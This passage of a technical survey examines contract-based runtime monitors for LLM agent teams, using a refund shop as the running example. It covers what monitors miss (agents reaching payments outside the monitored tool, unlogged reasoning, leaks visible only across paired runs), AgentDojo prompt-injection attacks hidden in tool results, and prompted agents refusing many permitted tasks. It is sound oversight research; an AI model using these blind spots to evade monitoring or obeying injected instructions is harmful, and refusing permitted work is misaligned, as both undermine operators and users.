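A monitor can never give a permanent verdict on "eventually confirmed" during the session, because the next action could always be a confirmation or another refund. ContrAgent keeps such a duty pending. Just before the session ends, it reminds the agent of every pending duty and records a failure if the agent still does nothing. An agent that runs for months without closing a session could therefore owe a customer a confirmation the whole time without breaching its contract. The shop can avoid this by treating each order as its own session or by setting a deadline.

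A monitor also needs a clock to check a deadline in minutes. An agent that has stopped acting produces no events, so a monitor that updates only on events will not detect that time has run out. *Runtime Verification of Contracts with Themulus*, by Aranda García, Cambronero and colleagues, solves this with a timer that updates the contract when a deadline passes. Its case study uses rules from Madrid's airport that give a passenger at the check-in desk five minutes to present a boarding pass. If she does nothing, the monitor reports the breach when the five minutes are up.

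### What halting a run can enforce

A monitor that reports a breach cannot always prevent one. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program and stop it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor observes one run, so whether a run complies with the policy must depend on that run alone. The monitor has no information about future steps, so it must stop a run before any point where ending would break the policy, even if later steps would have corrected the problem. It must also reject every bad run after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties, whose violations happen at a definite point, meet all three conditions.

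"No refund before approval" is a safety property, but "every refund is eventually confirmed" is not. Stopping the refund agent after an unconfirmed refund only ensures that the confirmation never comes. In Schneider's example, a monitor can forbid a seller who has taken a customer's money to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. ContrAgent has the same limitation. When a contract requires a certain tool call as the agent's next action, ContrAgent requests that call and rejects any other, but the session can still end without it.

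A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties by halting the program. Schneider considers a rule that no user may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program does not stop the clock, so the monitor can detect the breach but not prevent it. Halting can enforce a deadline counted in the agent's own steps, but only because a stopped agent never takes the step that would make it late.

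Monitors that can also suppress or insert actions can enforce more rules. For example, the refund team's monitor could send a standard confirmation itself. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes a hierarchy of such monitors and shows that those with finite memory can enforce a rule only if the rule's automaton cannot loop indefinitely while a duty is still owed. "Eventually confirmed" fails this test because the agent can go on looking up orders forever. A monitor that inserts a confirmation immediately after every refund enforces a stricter rule, which is probably good enough for the shop. This works for duties that a template can discharge. To do the same for refund decisions, the monitor would have to make sound decisions itself, which would make the policy checker unnecessary.

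### Assigning blame

ContrAgent combines the verdicts on a contract's assumption and guarantee into one of three values. The contract is IDLE if the assumption has permanently failed, because the contract then requires nothing of the agent. It is FAIL if the guarantee has permanently failed and the assumption has not. Otherwise it is ACTIVE, and the agent may still have pending duties.

Suppose the policy checker approves $140 without looking up the policy, and the refund agent pays $140. The refund agent's contract assumes that a policy lookup comes before every approval. It guarantees that the agent pays only the approved amount, and only once.

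| Event | Policy checker's contract | Refund agent's contract |
|---|---|---|
| The planner sends the request | ACTIVE | ACTIVE |
| The policy checker approves $140 without a lookup | FAIL | IDLE |
| The refund agent pays $140 | FAIL | IDLE |

The monitor correctly assigns blame to the policy checker, not the refund agent, but it can do this only if it observes both agents' events. A monitor that observed only the refund agent's events would record an ordinary approval and a matching payment, so it would report no violation.

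As with an outage of the policy service, the failed assumption exempts the refund agent from too much. The contract would still be IDLE if the agent had paid $1,400, so "Pay no more than the approved amount" belongs in a separate contract with no assumption.

Blame can also change during a run. Suppose the policy checker's contract assumes that the policy service returns the current policy throughout the session. At step 3, the checker breaches the contract by approving a request without a lookup. At step 9, the service returns an outdated policy. By ContrAgent's definitions, the contract is FAIL from step 3 and IDLE from step 9, so the checker is no longer blamed for its breach once an unrelated fault occurs. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that if an assumption depends on later events, attribution is conditional until the run is complete. This matters mainly for runs that the shop only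 logs, since live enforcement would have blocked the approval at step 3.

One remedy is to require the guarantee to hold until the assumption first fails, much like the condition that makes circular contracts sound. Blame then depends on which fails first. If the assumption is a safety property, later events cannot change the result.

Aranda García and colleagues make blame more explicit by naming a party in every duty. They also treat a permission as a duty on others to cooperate, so it fails when its holder tries to act and nobody else cooperates. If the policy checker has permission to read the policy and the service refuses the request, the checker is not at fault. A contract can also specify what follows a breach. Under the airport rules, an airline that prevents a passenger from carrying her bag on board must put it in the hold within 20 minutes.

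Programming-language research has dealt with faults that surface long after a handover. In Racket, one part of a program can pass another a function under a contract that it always returns a positive number. No test at the handover can establish this, so Racket wraps the function, checks each result and identifies the supplier as the source of the fault if one is negative, even if the call happens much later in another part of the program. An approval could carry a similar label naming the agent that issued it and the lookup it relied on, which would help when the approval passes through several agents before anyone acts on it. Later research on these systems also covers cases where the contract itself is at fault, because its checking code can misuse a value that another contract protects.

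Researchers disagree about which agent to blame when a team of agents fails. The instructions in *VerifyMAS* (2026) exclude agents that only followed a faulty agent's orders, unless their own action contributed to the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) blames a verifier that should have caught an earlier agent's invented fact, because the run was still recoverable until the verifier failed. If the shop's verifier closes the $140 case without looking anything up, these two rules can point to different agents. Human annotators also often disagree about who caused a failure, according to *Who Broke the System?* (2026). With role contracts, the monitor can report both the policy checker and the verifier, since each broke a guarantee. Role contracts also apply to successful runs, which methods for diagnosing failures never examine.

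### What the record leaves out

A monitor can judge only what its trace records. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. A refund agent with command-line access might reach the payment system without calling the payment tool. Xiao and colleagues concede that their counters depend on the surrounding software to report events faithfully, and that their check on where a value came from misses information that the model has reworded.

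Developers can make more of an agent's work visible by having it fetch information instead of putting that information in its prompt. Xie and colleagues loaded no documents into their agents' prompts, so an area chair that never opened a review left a different trace from one that read and dismissed it. If the shop puts the refund policy in the policy checker's prompt, a monitor can't detect whether the checker consulted it. Making the checker fetch the policy requires an extra call per case and puts more material, some of it perhaps confidential, into the logs.

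Even then, the checker can open the policy and ignore it. The shop could also require each approval to quote the clause it relies on, and a simple program could confirm that the quotation appears in the policy. This would catch invented clauses, but a checker could still decide first and find a suitable clause afterwards. *BLADE* (2026) tries to estimate more directly how an agent used information. It links each decision in a failed run to the earlier events the decision seems to draw on, then audits that use. A model makes these judgments and returns probabilities, so the audit adds the model's errors and the cost of running it.

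### Duties that no single run reveals

A more detailed record of one run cannot settle a duty that concerns several possible runs at once. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory. Let T be the set of all possible runs of a system. A trace property is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. One of the paper's examples is the requirement that the average response time over all runs be below one second, where whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) includes requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness in this class.

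Part of an area chair's duty to judge independently has the same form:

for all runs t and t′, if the paper and the arguments are the same, the decision is the same

The rule requires the chair to make the same decision in two runs, even if the number of reviewers on each side differs between them. If the chair accepts the paper in one run and rejects it in the other, the pair breaks the rule, though either decision could be an honest judgment. A monitor with only one run can only compare that run with itself, so the rule always holds.

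Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect a breach of a rule that only a combination of runs can break, because each run is compliant by itself. In their example, an assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It offers one time slot when the busy period is an ordinary meeting and a different one when it is a confidential interview. Neither offer is improper by itself, but together they show that the reason the user was busy affected the assistant's choice.

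The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, but it applies only to monitors that never raise a false alarm. A monitor could prevent all the leaks by blocking every offer made after the assistant has read the reason for a meeting, but it would also block most of the legitimate work. Developers can also withhold from a role the information that must not affect its output. This would be hard for the area chair, because the reviews show which side each reviewer takes even without scores.

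A policy checker that approves everything ignores the policy, even though nothing improper influences its decisions. It should roughly satisfy the requirement that for every run, there is another run with a different policy in which the decision changes. Watching live cases can never establish a breach of this requirement, because the next run might show the checker responding to the policy. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, explain that rules combining "for every run" with "there is another run" generally cannot be monitored by observation alone. They propose constructing the missing comparison runs with a function included in the specification. Nobody can write a function that predicts a language model's decisions, so for an agent the operator has to execute the second run.

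### Paired runs and their costs

A paired test fixes both inputs in advance, which narrows an open-ended duty to a specific question that can be settled with two runs. For a policy that allows refunds "where the damage is serious", the inputs might be refund requests for a kettle with a scratched lid and for one that caught fire. The test runs need a copy of the database and a simulated payment tool.

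Model calls for such tests can be cheap. Xie and colleagues spent about $3,000 on the agents in their 12,392 episodes, or about 50 cents per pair. Designing the pairs is harder, because they must differ only in the respect under test. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) describes an early benchmark in which a language model had to tell whether an assistant had shown a user someone else's data. Two LLM judges approved the whole benchmark, but the wrong value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a model could score well without detecting any leak.

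Agents also vary from run to run, so a difference between two answers may be due to chance. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference the tester wants to detect. With the same significance level and chance of detection as in the earlier calculation for success rates, the shop would need about 90 runs of each version to distinguish approval rates of 50% and 70%, and about 385 to distinguish 50% and 60%. If the agent always approves one version and always refuses the other, a single run of each is enough.

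The tester must also decide which parts of the output to compare. Two runs of a language model rarely produce identical text, so flagging every difference would flag almost everything. In Xu's experiments, monitors that compared only the requested item caught nearly all leaks in that item but about 1% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that compared the whole reply caught 90% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 76% of clean replies. Pandey and colleagues nearly reported a false leak because their software counted a word that varied with phrasing, although the agent had offered the same time slots in both conditions.

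### What an LLM judge can add

An LLM judge that reads a single trace may still find evidence of neglect, such as a report that never mentions the minority's argument. Xu gives an upper limit on how well any judge of single traces can do:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of breaches the judge catches and the share of clean runs it passes. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the traces of compliant and non-compliant agents differ. It is 0 if both kinds of agent produce the same traces equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same trace. So if a chair that counts votes writes exactly the kind of report a careful chair would, no judge can do better than chance at telling the two apart.

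The judges Xu tested fell well short of the limit. In a test where a 20-line program could identify every leak, nine models averaged 61% accuracy, which rose to about 84% when they were told what to look for. These models were no newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Current models would probably do better, but they could not exceed the limit.

Asking a judge to imagine the second run does not help. Xu's judges stayed at 50% when they predicted what the assistant would have answered under other circumstances, and only about 1% of those predictions were correct. They reached 90% when they had an actual second run and a rule for comparing the two. Pandey and colleagues found similar results with nine models, mostly from 2026. The models almost never objected to the scheduling assistant's actions when they judged one run step by step, but eight of the nine flagged the leak every time when they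 saw both runs.

Judges work best with paired runs, especially when the outputs are long reports that a program cannot easily compare. The shop then pays for both agent runs and the judge. Even a clear result describes only the agent's general tendency. If the policy checker gives the same answer for the scratched kettle and the burnt one in every test, the shop knows that the checker does not weigh damage reliably, but not which of last week's refunds it would have decided differently if it had weighed damage properly.

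## Turning plain-language duties into checkable contracts

A monitor can check many duties from a single trace once somebody has translated the English sentence into a formula about events. Language models now do much of this translation, which can only cover duties that someone has written down. They handle short, explicit rules well but have more trouble with exceptions, long legal texts and rules that give different roles different permissions.

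### From a sentence to a monitor

Suppose the online shop starts accepting damage claims and lets its verifier approve them. Each claim cites documents, such as a receipt, a photo and a repairer's report. The verifier's prompt contains the sentence "The verifier must check the evidence before approving."

The first step is to find the sentences that state duties. AgentPex, which Sharma and colleagues used to audit customer-service runs, gives a language model the agent's prompt and tool descriptions and asks it to list only the rules they state outright. The model looks for words such as "always", "never" and "must", and returns an empty list if it finds no rules. This takes five model calls and about 35,000 tokens, and has to be repeated only when the prompt or the tools change.

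The next step is to separate the assumption from the guarantee. The verifier depends on a document store to return the cited documents, so that belongs in the assumption, and checking them before approval belongs in the guarantee. It is easy to assume too much. If the contract assumes that every document is available, one missing photo releases the verifier from the whole duty. Song avoids this by giving each required piece of evidence a status: found, searched for without a match, lookup failed, or out of date. A search for earlier refunds can come back empty because it found no match or because it crashed, but only the first is evidence that there were none.

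The translator then chooses the predicates. "Approves" is simple because the verifier calls an approval tool. For "checks the evidence", the translator has to pick an observable event, such as opening a document, because the phrase doesn't name one. When Xiao and colleagues prepare a contract for ContrAgent, a language model first writes the formula with placeholders. An ordinary program then replaces each placeholder with a predicate from a fixed list.

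If "open" is true whenever the verifier opens any document in the claim, the formula is

(¬approve U open) ∨ G ¬approve

This has the same form as "no refund before approval". A person who knows the job but not the logic can check it once a program has translated it back into English. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed templates for this, and the user has to confirm the resulting sentence before the system acts on it. A language model would write a smoother sentence, but it might describe what the author meant instead of what the formula means. If the translator had written G(approve → F open), the templates would give something like "always, if the verifier approves, then eventually it opens a document", and a careful reader would notice that the verifier could open the document after approving.

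### Checking the rules for conflicts

Rules that make sense individually can contradict each other. Suppose one rule limits the verifier to five document lookups per case to save money, and another requires at least eight to satisfy auditors. ContrAgent tests whether any run could satisfy the assumptions and guarantees of all contracts together. If none could, it lists every minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of contracts that cannot all hold together but could if any one were removed. In this example, the author sees the two lookup rules instead of the whole library. ContrAgent does not report a conflict if the assumptions in a core already exclude each other, as when one contract assumes that the document store is working and another assumes that it is down.

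This test can miss conflicts that arise only in certain situations. For example, one rule might require the verifier to retry immediately after a failed lookup, and another might require it to escalate immediately:

G(failed → X retry) and G(failed → X escalate)

A run without any failed lookup satisfies both rules, so the test finds no conflict. The author has to add the condition that a lookup fails at some point (F failed) to expose the conflict. Someone still has to decide which rule should take priority.

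### Three versions of one duty

Requiring the verifier to open any one document is a very weak reading of "check the evidence". Suppose a claim cites a receipt, a photo and a repairer's report, and the verifier opens only the receipt before approving the claim. The table applies three versions of the duty to this run.

| Version | Formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier opened some evidence | (¬approve U open) ∨ G ¬approve | Passes |
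| The verifier opened every cited document | G(approve → all_opened) | Fails |
| The approval agrees with what the documents say | G(approve → agrees) | Needs a judgment of meaning |

To evaluate "all_opened", the monitor keeps a list of the cited documents and crosses each one off when the store returns it. This is easy if the claim form lists documents by number and harder if the customer mentions them in prose. Counting calls instead would let a verifier satisfy "at least three documents opened" by opening the receipt three times. A claim that cites no documents passes the strict version, since there is nothing to open, but fails the weak version, so the shop should use both.

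The formula for agreement is just as short, but a program can't tell from the trace whether the approval agrees with the documents. The trace contains the text of the receipt but not of the other two documents, so whoever judges the approval has to fetch them. If the repairer blamed the customer for dropping the kettle, the approval contradicts the repairer's report and the run fails. If the repairer confirmed a manufacturing fault, the run passes, even though the verifier never read the report.

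Checking that the decision agrees with the documents therefore tests whether the decision was right. A negligent verifier can pass by luck without opening them all, just as it can when the shop grades only the final database. Checking that the verifier opened every document covers part of the work, but a verifier can open all three and approve regardless of what they say. A shop that cares about both the decision and the work needs both checks.

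### How accurately models write the formulas

In these studies, language models wrote syntactically valid specifications far more often than correct ones. Dantas and colleagues cite an older result for a planning language, in which GPT-4o wrote valid problem descriptions 96% of the time but correct ones only 25% of the time. They warn that checking behaviour against a wrong specification gives false assurance, because the verdict "no violation found" looks the same whether or not the specification is correct. Smaller and more specialized systems show a similar gap in temporal logic. The system presented in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) wrote valid formulas for 93.7% of sentences and correct ones for 27.8%. The best of three older general models on the same test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 15.4% right. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model reached 92.8% validity and 38.5% correctness.

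Newer general models have scored much higher, though on different sentences. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from real software documents, had six models translate each one five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. On a single attempt, GPT 5.2 was right 83% of the time and GPT 5-mini, the weakest, 63%. With five attempts, four of the models produced at least one correct formula for 14 of the 15 requirements, but someone then has to pick out the correct one. An earlier tool, nl2spec (2023), makes this easier by showing which phrase produced each part of the formula, so a user can correct one part without rewriting the rest.

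About a quarter of the 450 formulas were wrong, and the models did especially badly on two requirements. One allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models translated it correctly only 17% of the time. They tended to write that if neither condition holds, the override is allowed. That formula doesn't forbid an override when one of the conditions does hold, so such an override doesn't violate it. A shop could make the same mistake with "refunds are allowed except on sale items". A monitor that checks "if the item is not on sale, a refund is allowed" will pass every refund on a sale item. Translating the formula back into English doesn't help much, because the resulting sentence is true and sounds right.

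The other requirement was that only the person who started a call could talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models got it right 27% of the time, and their wrong answers often covered the talker or the listeners but not both. This is worrying for role contracts, which contain many rules of this kind, such as "Only the refund agent may pay, and the other agents may only propose payments."

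Bayat and colleagues ran a larger and more artificial test. They generated 1,475 formulas at random, turned them into English with templates and had language models paraphrase the results. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, recovering 69% of the formulas when its prompt included examples. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and the largest had 80 parts and up to nine nested temporal operators, far more than any refund policy has. The result therefore probably understates how well the model would translate a typical duty. Some of the errors also came from faulty paraphrases. After reviewing the ones that every model had failed on, Bayat and colleagues rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about 10 points.

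Other benchmarks also contain ambiguous English. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) examined four of them in *NeuroSTAR* and found that in two, 31% of the sentences could be read either strictly or loosely. "First check the evidence, then approve" could mean that no approval may come before the check. It could also mean only that an approval follows a check at some point, in which case a verifier could approve, open the evidence and approve again. The answer keys of both benchmarks consistently use the looser reading, so a translator tuned to score well on them may learn to prefer it, even though it would be wrong for nearly any duty in the refund team.

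Longer texts leave more room for disagreement between translations. Saha and colleagues had four generators based on language models translate the same texts into formulas. On a benchmark whose sentences averaged nine words, all four formulas had the same meaning in 87% of cases. On sections of Virginia's driving laws, which averaged 273 words, all four agreed in only 25%. Their system, NeuroSTAR, uses such disagreements to revise the formulas. It computes example runs that one formula accepts and another rejects, has a model judge which of these runs the text allows, and asks the generators to revise their formulas accordingly. When a list of propositions was supplied in advance, the formulas for 89 of the 106 laws reviewed met a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness.

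People could review contracts the same way. A shop manager who cannot read temporal logic can still decide whether "approve, open, approve again" should pass. The method only produces runs on which the generators disagree, so it will not reveal a mistake they all share.

The stronger models released since these tests probably make fewer logical errors. But no model can work out from the sentence alone what the shop means by "first".

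### Wrong formulas, misread events and missing rules

A monitor can miss a breach even when its formulas are correct. It may misclassify events, for example by counting a failed attempt to open the report as a successful one. Or the contract may have no rule for the duty. A missing rule is the hardest of these errors to notice because it never causes a false alarm, and every run passes.

*ShieldAgent* (2025) describes a system that turns policy documents into logical rules and checks a web agent's actions against them. On the paper's own benchmark of unsafe runs, the system identified 90.1% of the violated rules, compared with 31.5% for GPT-4o when given the whole policy in a single prompt. This rule recall is a good result for detection, but a poor measure of how accurately the system translated the policies into rules. The unsafe runs came from attacks designed to make the agent violate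 rules that had already been extracted, so a duty that the extraction had missed would hardly affect the score.

Sharma and colleagues checked AgentPex's extraction more directly, though only for the telecom agent. They sampled ten extracted rules and found nine fully stated in the prompt. The tenth had lost a condition from the prompt. They also sampled ten passages of the prompt and found nine of them among the extracted rules. The missing one was about data formatting, which AgentPex isn't meant to cover. Nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to over 99%, so these checks rule out very poor extraction but little else. The lost condition fits Newcomb and Ochoa's results, where the most common error was leaving out part of the requirement.

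Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that missing rules can matter more than misread events. When they replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, ContrAgent detected 75.1% of them. They then corrected every reading of the most influential predicate, which records whether the agent's main action succeeded. Detection rose to 75.4%, or about 16 more runs. They attribute the more than 1,300 unsafe runs that still went undetected to gaps in what the contracts cover.

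That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not fully establish it. Correcting one predicate leaves errors in the others, and better readings cannot fix any misses caused by a wrong formula. SOPBench also makes both misread predicates and wrong formulas unlikely. It supplies its procedures as structured constraints, so nobody had to translate them from English, and its most important predicates come directly from the tool calls. Xiao and colleagues expect misreadings to matter more for predicates about the content of messages.

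ContrAgent's contract library for τ²-bench deliberately includes only mechanically decidable rules. It has 37 across all three policies, whereas AgentPex extracted 104 rules for the airline agent alone. AgentPex's rules overlap, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a library like ContrAgent's omits a large part of a written policy.

### Fixed vocabularies and LLM judges

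A fixed list of predicates prevents several common mistakes. The models in Newcomb and Ochoa's study often packed several conditions into one proposition. Others of their mistakes came from defining "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as separate propositions, which let a formula treat both as true at once. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model its propositions in advance.

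The model still has to connect the words of a rule to the right items on the list. When Bayat and colleagues replaced abstract propositions with regions that a robot could visit, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate was 48%. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) also found a severe drop in accuracy when translators had to tie propositions to a concrete setting. ContrAgent leaves this step to an ordinary program, which makes the step repeatable but not necessarily faithful to the rule. For "check the evidence", the closest item on its list is a call that opens a document. A fixed vocabulary therefore tends to reduce a duty to its most visible part, so a shop can end up with the weak version of the verifier's rule without anyone choosing it.

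An LLM judge is the obvious alternative for rules about meaning. Sharma and colleagues recommend sorting the rules explicitly, so that programs check the mechanical ones and judges see only the rest. Song's method does this within each contract, and a run passes only if both kinds of check succeed. If the judge cannot decide whether a run meets a safety rule, the run counts as a failure. If the rule is about quality, Song leaves the run out of the success rate and reports it separately. This is sensible, because if undecided safety cases counted as passes, a judge that failed to decide more often would produce a higher success rate.

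Judges are also slow. AgentPex needs about nine model calls and 139 seconds to evaluate one trace, which is fine for an overnight audit but too slow to run before every approval. The shop can reduce the judge's work by requiring the verifier to state the purchase date, the item's value and the cause of the damage in each approval, and to cite a document for each of the three. A program can then compare the date and value with the receipt, and the judge has to decide only whether the repairer's report supports the stated cause.

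### Writing duties as contracts from the start

Such a form is a small step toward writing duties as contracts from the start, instead of extracting them from a prompt later. In Song's method, the business owner and an engineer write one contract for each important decision. Each contract has separate fields for what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must ask for clarification, withhold a decision or pass the case to a person. Every rule has a permanent number, and an automatic check confirms that at least one test scenario and one evaluator cover it. For the verifier, whoever fills in the form would have to decide what happens when the repairer's report will not open, which the original sentence leaves to the agent.

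Similar rules apply to handoffs between agents. The sender must list verified facts, unverified hypotheses and known gaps in the evidence separately, and the receiver may not treat a hypothesis as a fact without checking it. This would have helped in the audited airline run where an agent passed on a customer's false claim to be a Gold member, if the agent had listed the claim as an unverified hypothesis.

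Song offers no controlled experiment to show that contracts written this way catch more failures. Mao and colleagues measured failures in software teams whose roles come with lists of required inputs and outputs. In the best case, total failures fell 70%, from 112 to 34. With a different model and larger programs, they fell only from 103 to 90. GPT-4o counted the failures. The teams also received structured messages and a fixed sequence of stages with checks in between. Mao and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the contracts' share of the improvement is unknown.

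### Duties that nobody wrote down

All of these methods start from duties that a person can state. An experienced claims handler may phone the repairer when a report has no date, or look more closely at a third claim for a broken kettle from the same address, without ever having seen a rule about either. AgentPex deliberately leaves out such unwritten norms, because a model allowed to infer rules might also invent them.

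Song's method can reveal some unwritten norms. It compares every live run with the contract and sends cases that no rule covers back to the contract's owner. At least two experts also label a sample of cases independently, and if they keep disagreeing, Song usually takes this to mean that a rule is ambiguous. That seems right for a refund limit. But two competent handlers might disagree about the undated report because the case is close, and a rule that forced them to agree could make the decisions worse. The method also depends on the experts' time, which Song considers the usual constraint on a project's schedule.

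Contracts are still useful for such work despite the objection, because good judgment about a damage claim requires at least reading the documents, and a monitor can check that. But the objection does limit what the shop can conclude from a compliance rate, since the monitor counts only written rules. The shop could estimate how much is missing by asking an experienced handler to review a random sample of runs that passed every rule. If the handler finds real faults in 12 runs out of 100, the contract has gaps that better translation would not have revealed.

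## Trials of contract monitors on agents

A monitor with a correct contract can still block legitimate work, slow the agent down or raise more alarms than anyone has time to read. In trials, contract monitors do very well on procedures written as explicit rules. The evidence is much weaker for softer rules and for roles in teams, largely because researchers scored their systems with measures defined within those same systems.

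### Explicit procedures

Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent live on SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service domains, including banks, hotels and a driving-licence office. Each task comes with a procedure written as structured constraints, a starting database and a label showing whether the procedure permits the customer's request. They ran 40 tasks per domain under four conditions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. In the table, success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that ended with the action correctly blocked.

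| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure and no guard | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Nobody had told the unguarded agent what the procedure was, so the 32% does not measure disobedience, and the prompted agent is the better comparison. The agent under contracts scored only 4 points higher than the prompted agent on safety but 26 points higher on success, because the prompted agent refused many requests that the procedure allows. In the hotel domain, the prompted agent completed 30% of the permitted tasks, while the agent under contracts completed all of them. The second language model refused even more, allowing only about a quarter of the legitimate work.

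The agent under contracts did not have the procedure in its prompt, so it found out about each rule when ContrAgent blocked a call and reported the missing step. None of the four conditions combined contracts with a prompt containing the procedure, though most companies would probably use both.

Most of the problems occurred in two domains. In healthcare, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after being told that a call was blocked, although it was free to do so. In the university domain, safety stayed at 83%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's scoring, which could not distinguish a permitted change the agent had made from the forbidden one.

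The averages hide a strong effect of the procedure's length. Each cell below gives success and then safety, in percent.

| Rules in the procedure | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 93 / 79 | 82 / 44 | 84 / 29 | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| Procedure in the prompt | 87 / 100 | 62 / 98 | 73 / 83 | 48 / 90 | 18 / 84 |
| Contracts | 78 / 100 | 77 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 83 / 92 | 100 / 100 |

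With one or two rules, the prompt and the contracts were both perfectly safe, but the prompted agent completed more tasks. A shop whose whole refund policy is a $100 limit may not need a monitor for safety or task completion. But with ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks.

The comparison also depends on the model. On the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%, while safety under contracts stayed at 98%. Success under contracts fell to 68%, since a monitor that blocks a weak agent's harmful actions cannot complete the task for it. Both models date from 2025. The leading models of late 2026 may follow long procedures much better, which would narrow the contracts' advantage.

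This is good evidence that enforcement works when the rules are explicit. It is weaker evidence that a contract captures a duty, because Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from the same procedures that determine the benchmark's labels. In the replay of recorded SOPBench runs, the contracts caught 75% of the unsafe runs overall but only 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. If they had stopped 55% of the forbidden actions in the live trial, safety would have risen from 32% to about 69%, rather than to 98%. Xiao and colleagues do not explain the difference. The recorded agents may have had the procedure in their prompts, which would leave mostly subtler breaches for the contracts to catch.

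Their other two trials used only recordings. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, calendar entries and other tool results. ContrAgent blocked consequential actions on any target that came from a tool result, unless the user had named it or the task required it. Across 22 models, this reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false alarms on 0.8% of legitimate work. Contracts mined from the recorded attacks reduced the rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested them on those same attacks, so this figure doesn't show how well they would block new ones. Even the 5.3% result depended on using the benchmark's reference solutions to identify legitimate targets. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the agent only repeated the attacker's text in its reply. On R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent interactions,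 the contracts flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records they flagged were unsafe. Those contracts were based on R-Judge's list of risks, which gave them an advantage on this test.

### Other systems that enforce rules

ContrAgent is one of several systems that check an agent's actions against written rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes rules that each specify a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. One rule runs before a bank transfer and prompts the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules can refer to the results of earlier tool calls but not to those of current or future calls. The table also includes VeriGuard, FORGE and ProbGuard, which Xiao and colleagues and Bhardwaj describe.

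| System | What it can express | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Conditions on the current action and its context, with a response such as stopping or asking the user | Before an action, after a change of state or when the agent finishes |
| Agent-C | The order of steps and conditions on earlier results | While the model is generating a call |
| VeriGuard | Policies that a language model writes as program code | By formal verification before use, then during the run |
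| FORGE | Conditions on what has already happened, but no duty to act later | At each action, with a verdict of permit or deny |
| ProbGuard | The estimated risk of a future breach, from a learned model of the agent | During the run, with a response once the risk passes a threshold |
| ContrAgent | Order, counts, limits and duties to act later | Before each call and at the end of the session |

FORGE could enforce "no refund before approval" but not "confirm every refund". Agent-C needs control over the model's individual output tokens, so it is hard to use with a model available only through a provider's API.

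According to Xiao and colleagues, neither Agent-C nor FORGE separates assumptions from guarantees. AgentSpec's grammar has no construct for assumptions either. An AgentSpec condition could check whether the policy service is working, but AgentSpec would treat it like any other condition. If it then blocked a refund, it would not report whether the agent or the service was at fault. This is an inconvenience for a single agent, but in a team, where each role depends on the others, it removes much of the reason for having role contracts.

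In tests by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, AgentSpec worked better with rules written by hand than with rules written by a language model. With handwritten rules, it stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions, every hazardous action by simulated robots and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios. When o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the rules, AgentSpec caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the robots' hazardous actions, and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. False alarms were still rare, as 96% of the robot actions flagged by o1's rules were hazardous. The main weakness of these rules was that they did not cover some dangers.

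### Soft rules for a financial adviser

Many duties concern how an agent talks to people, and an agent can break them slightly without doing much harm. Bhardwaj designed Agent Behavioral Contracts with such duties in mind. Each contract has four parts:

- preconditions, which must hold before the session begins
- invariants, which must hold at every step, such as "reveal no personal data"
- governance rules, which limit the agent's actions, such as how much it may spend
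- recovery steps, which the system takes after certain breaches

Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. A single breach of a hard rule breaks the contract, but an agent may violate a soft rule, such as keeping a professional tone, for a while if it recovers.

Bhardwaj turns this into a measure with three parameters. An agent satisfies a contract at level (p, δ, k) if, in sessions whose preconditions hold,

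P(every hard rule holds at every step) ≥ p

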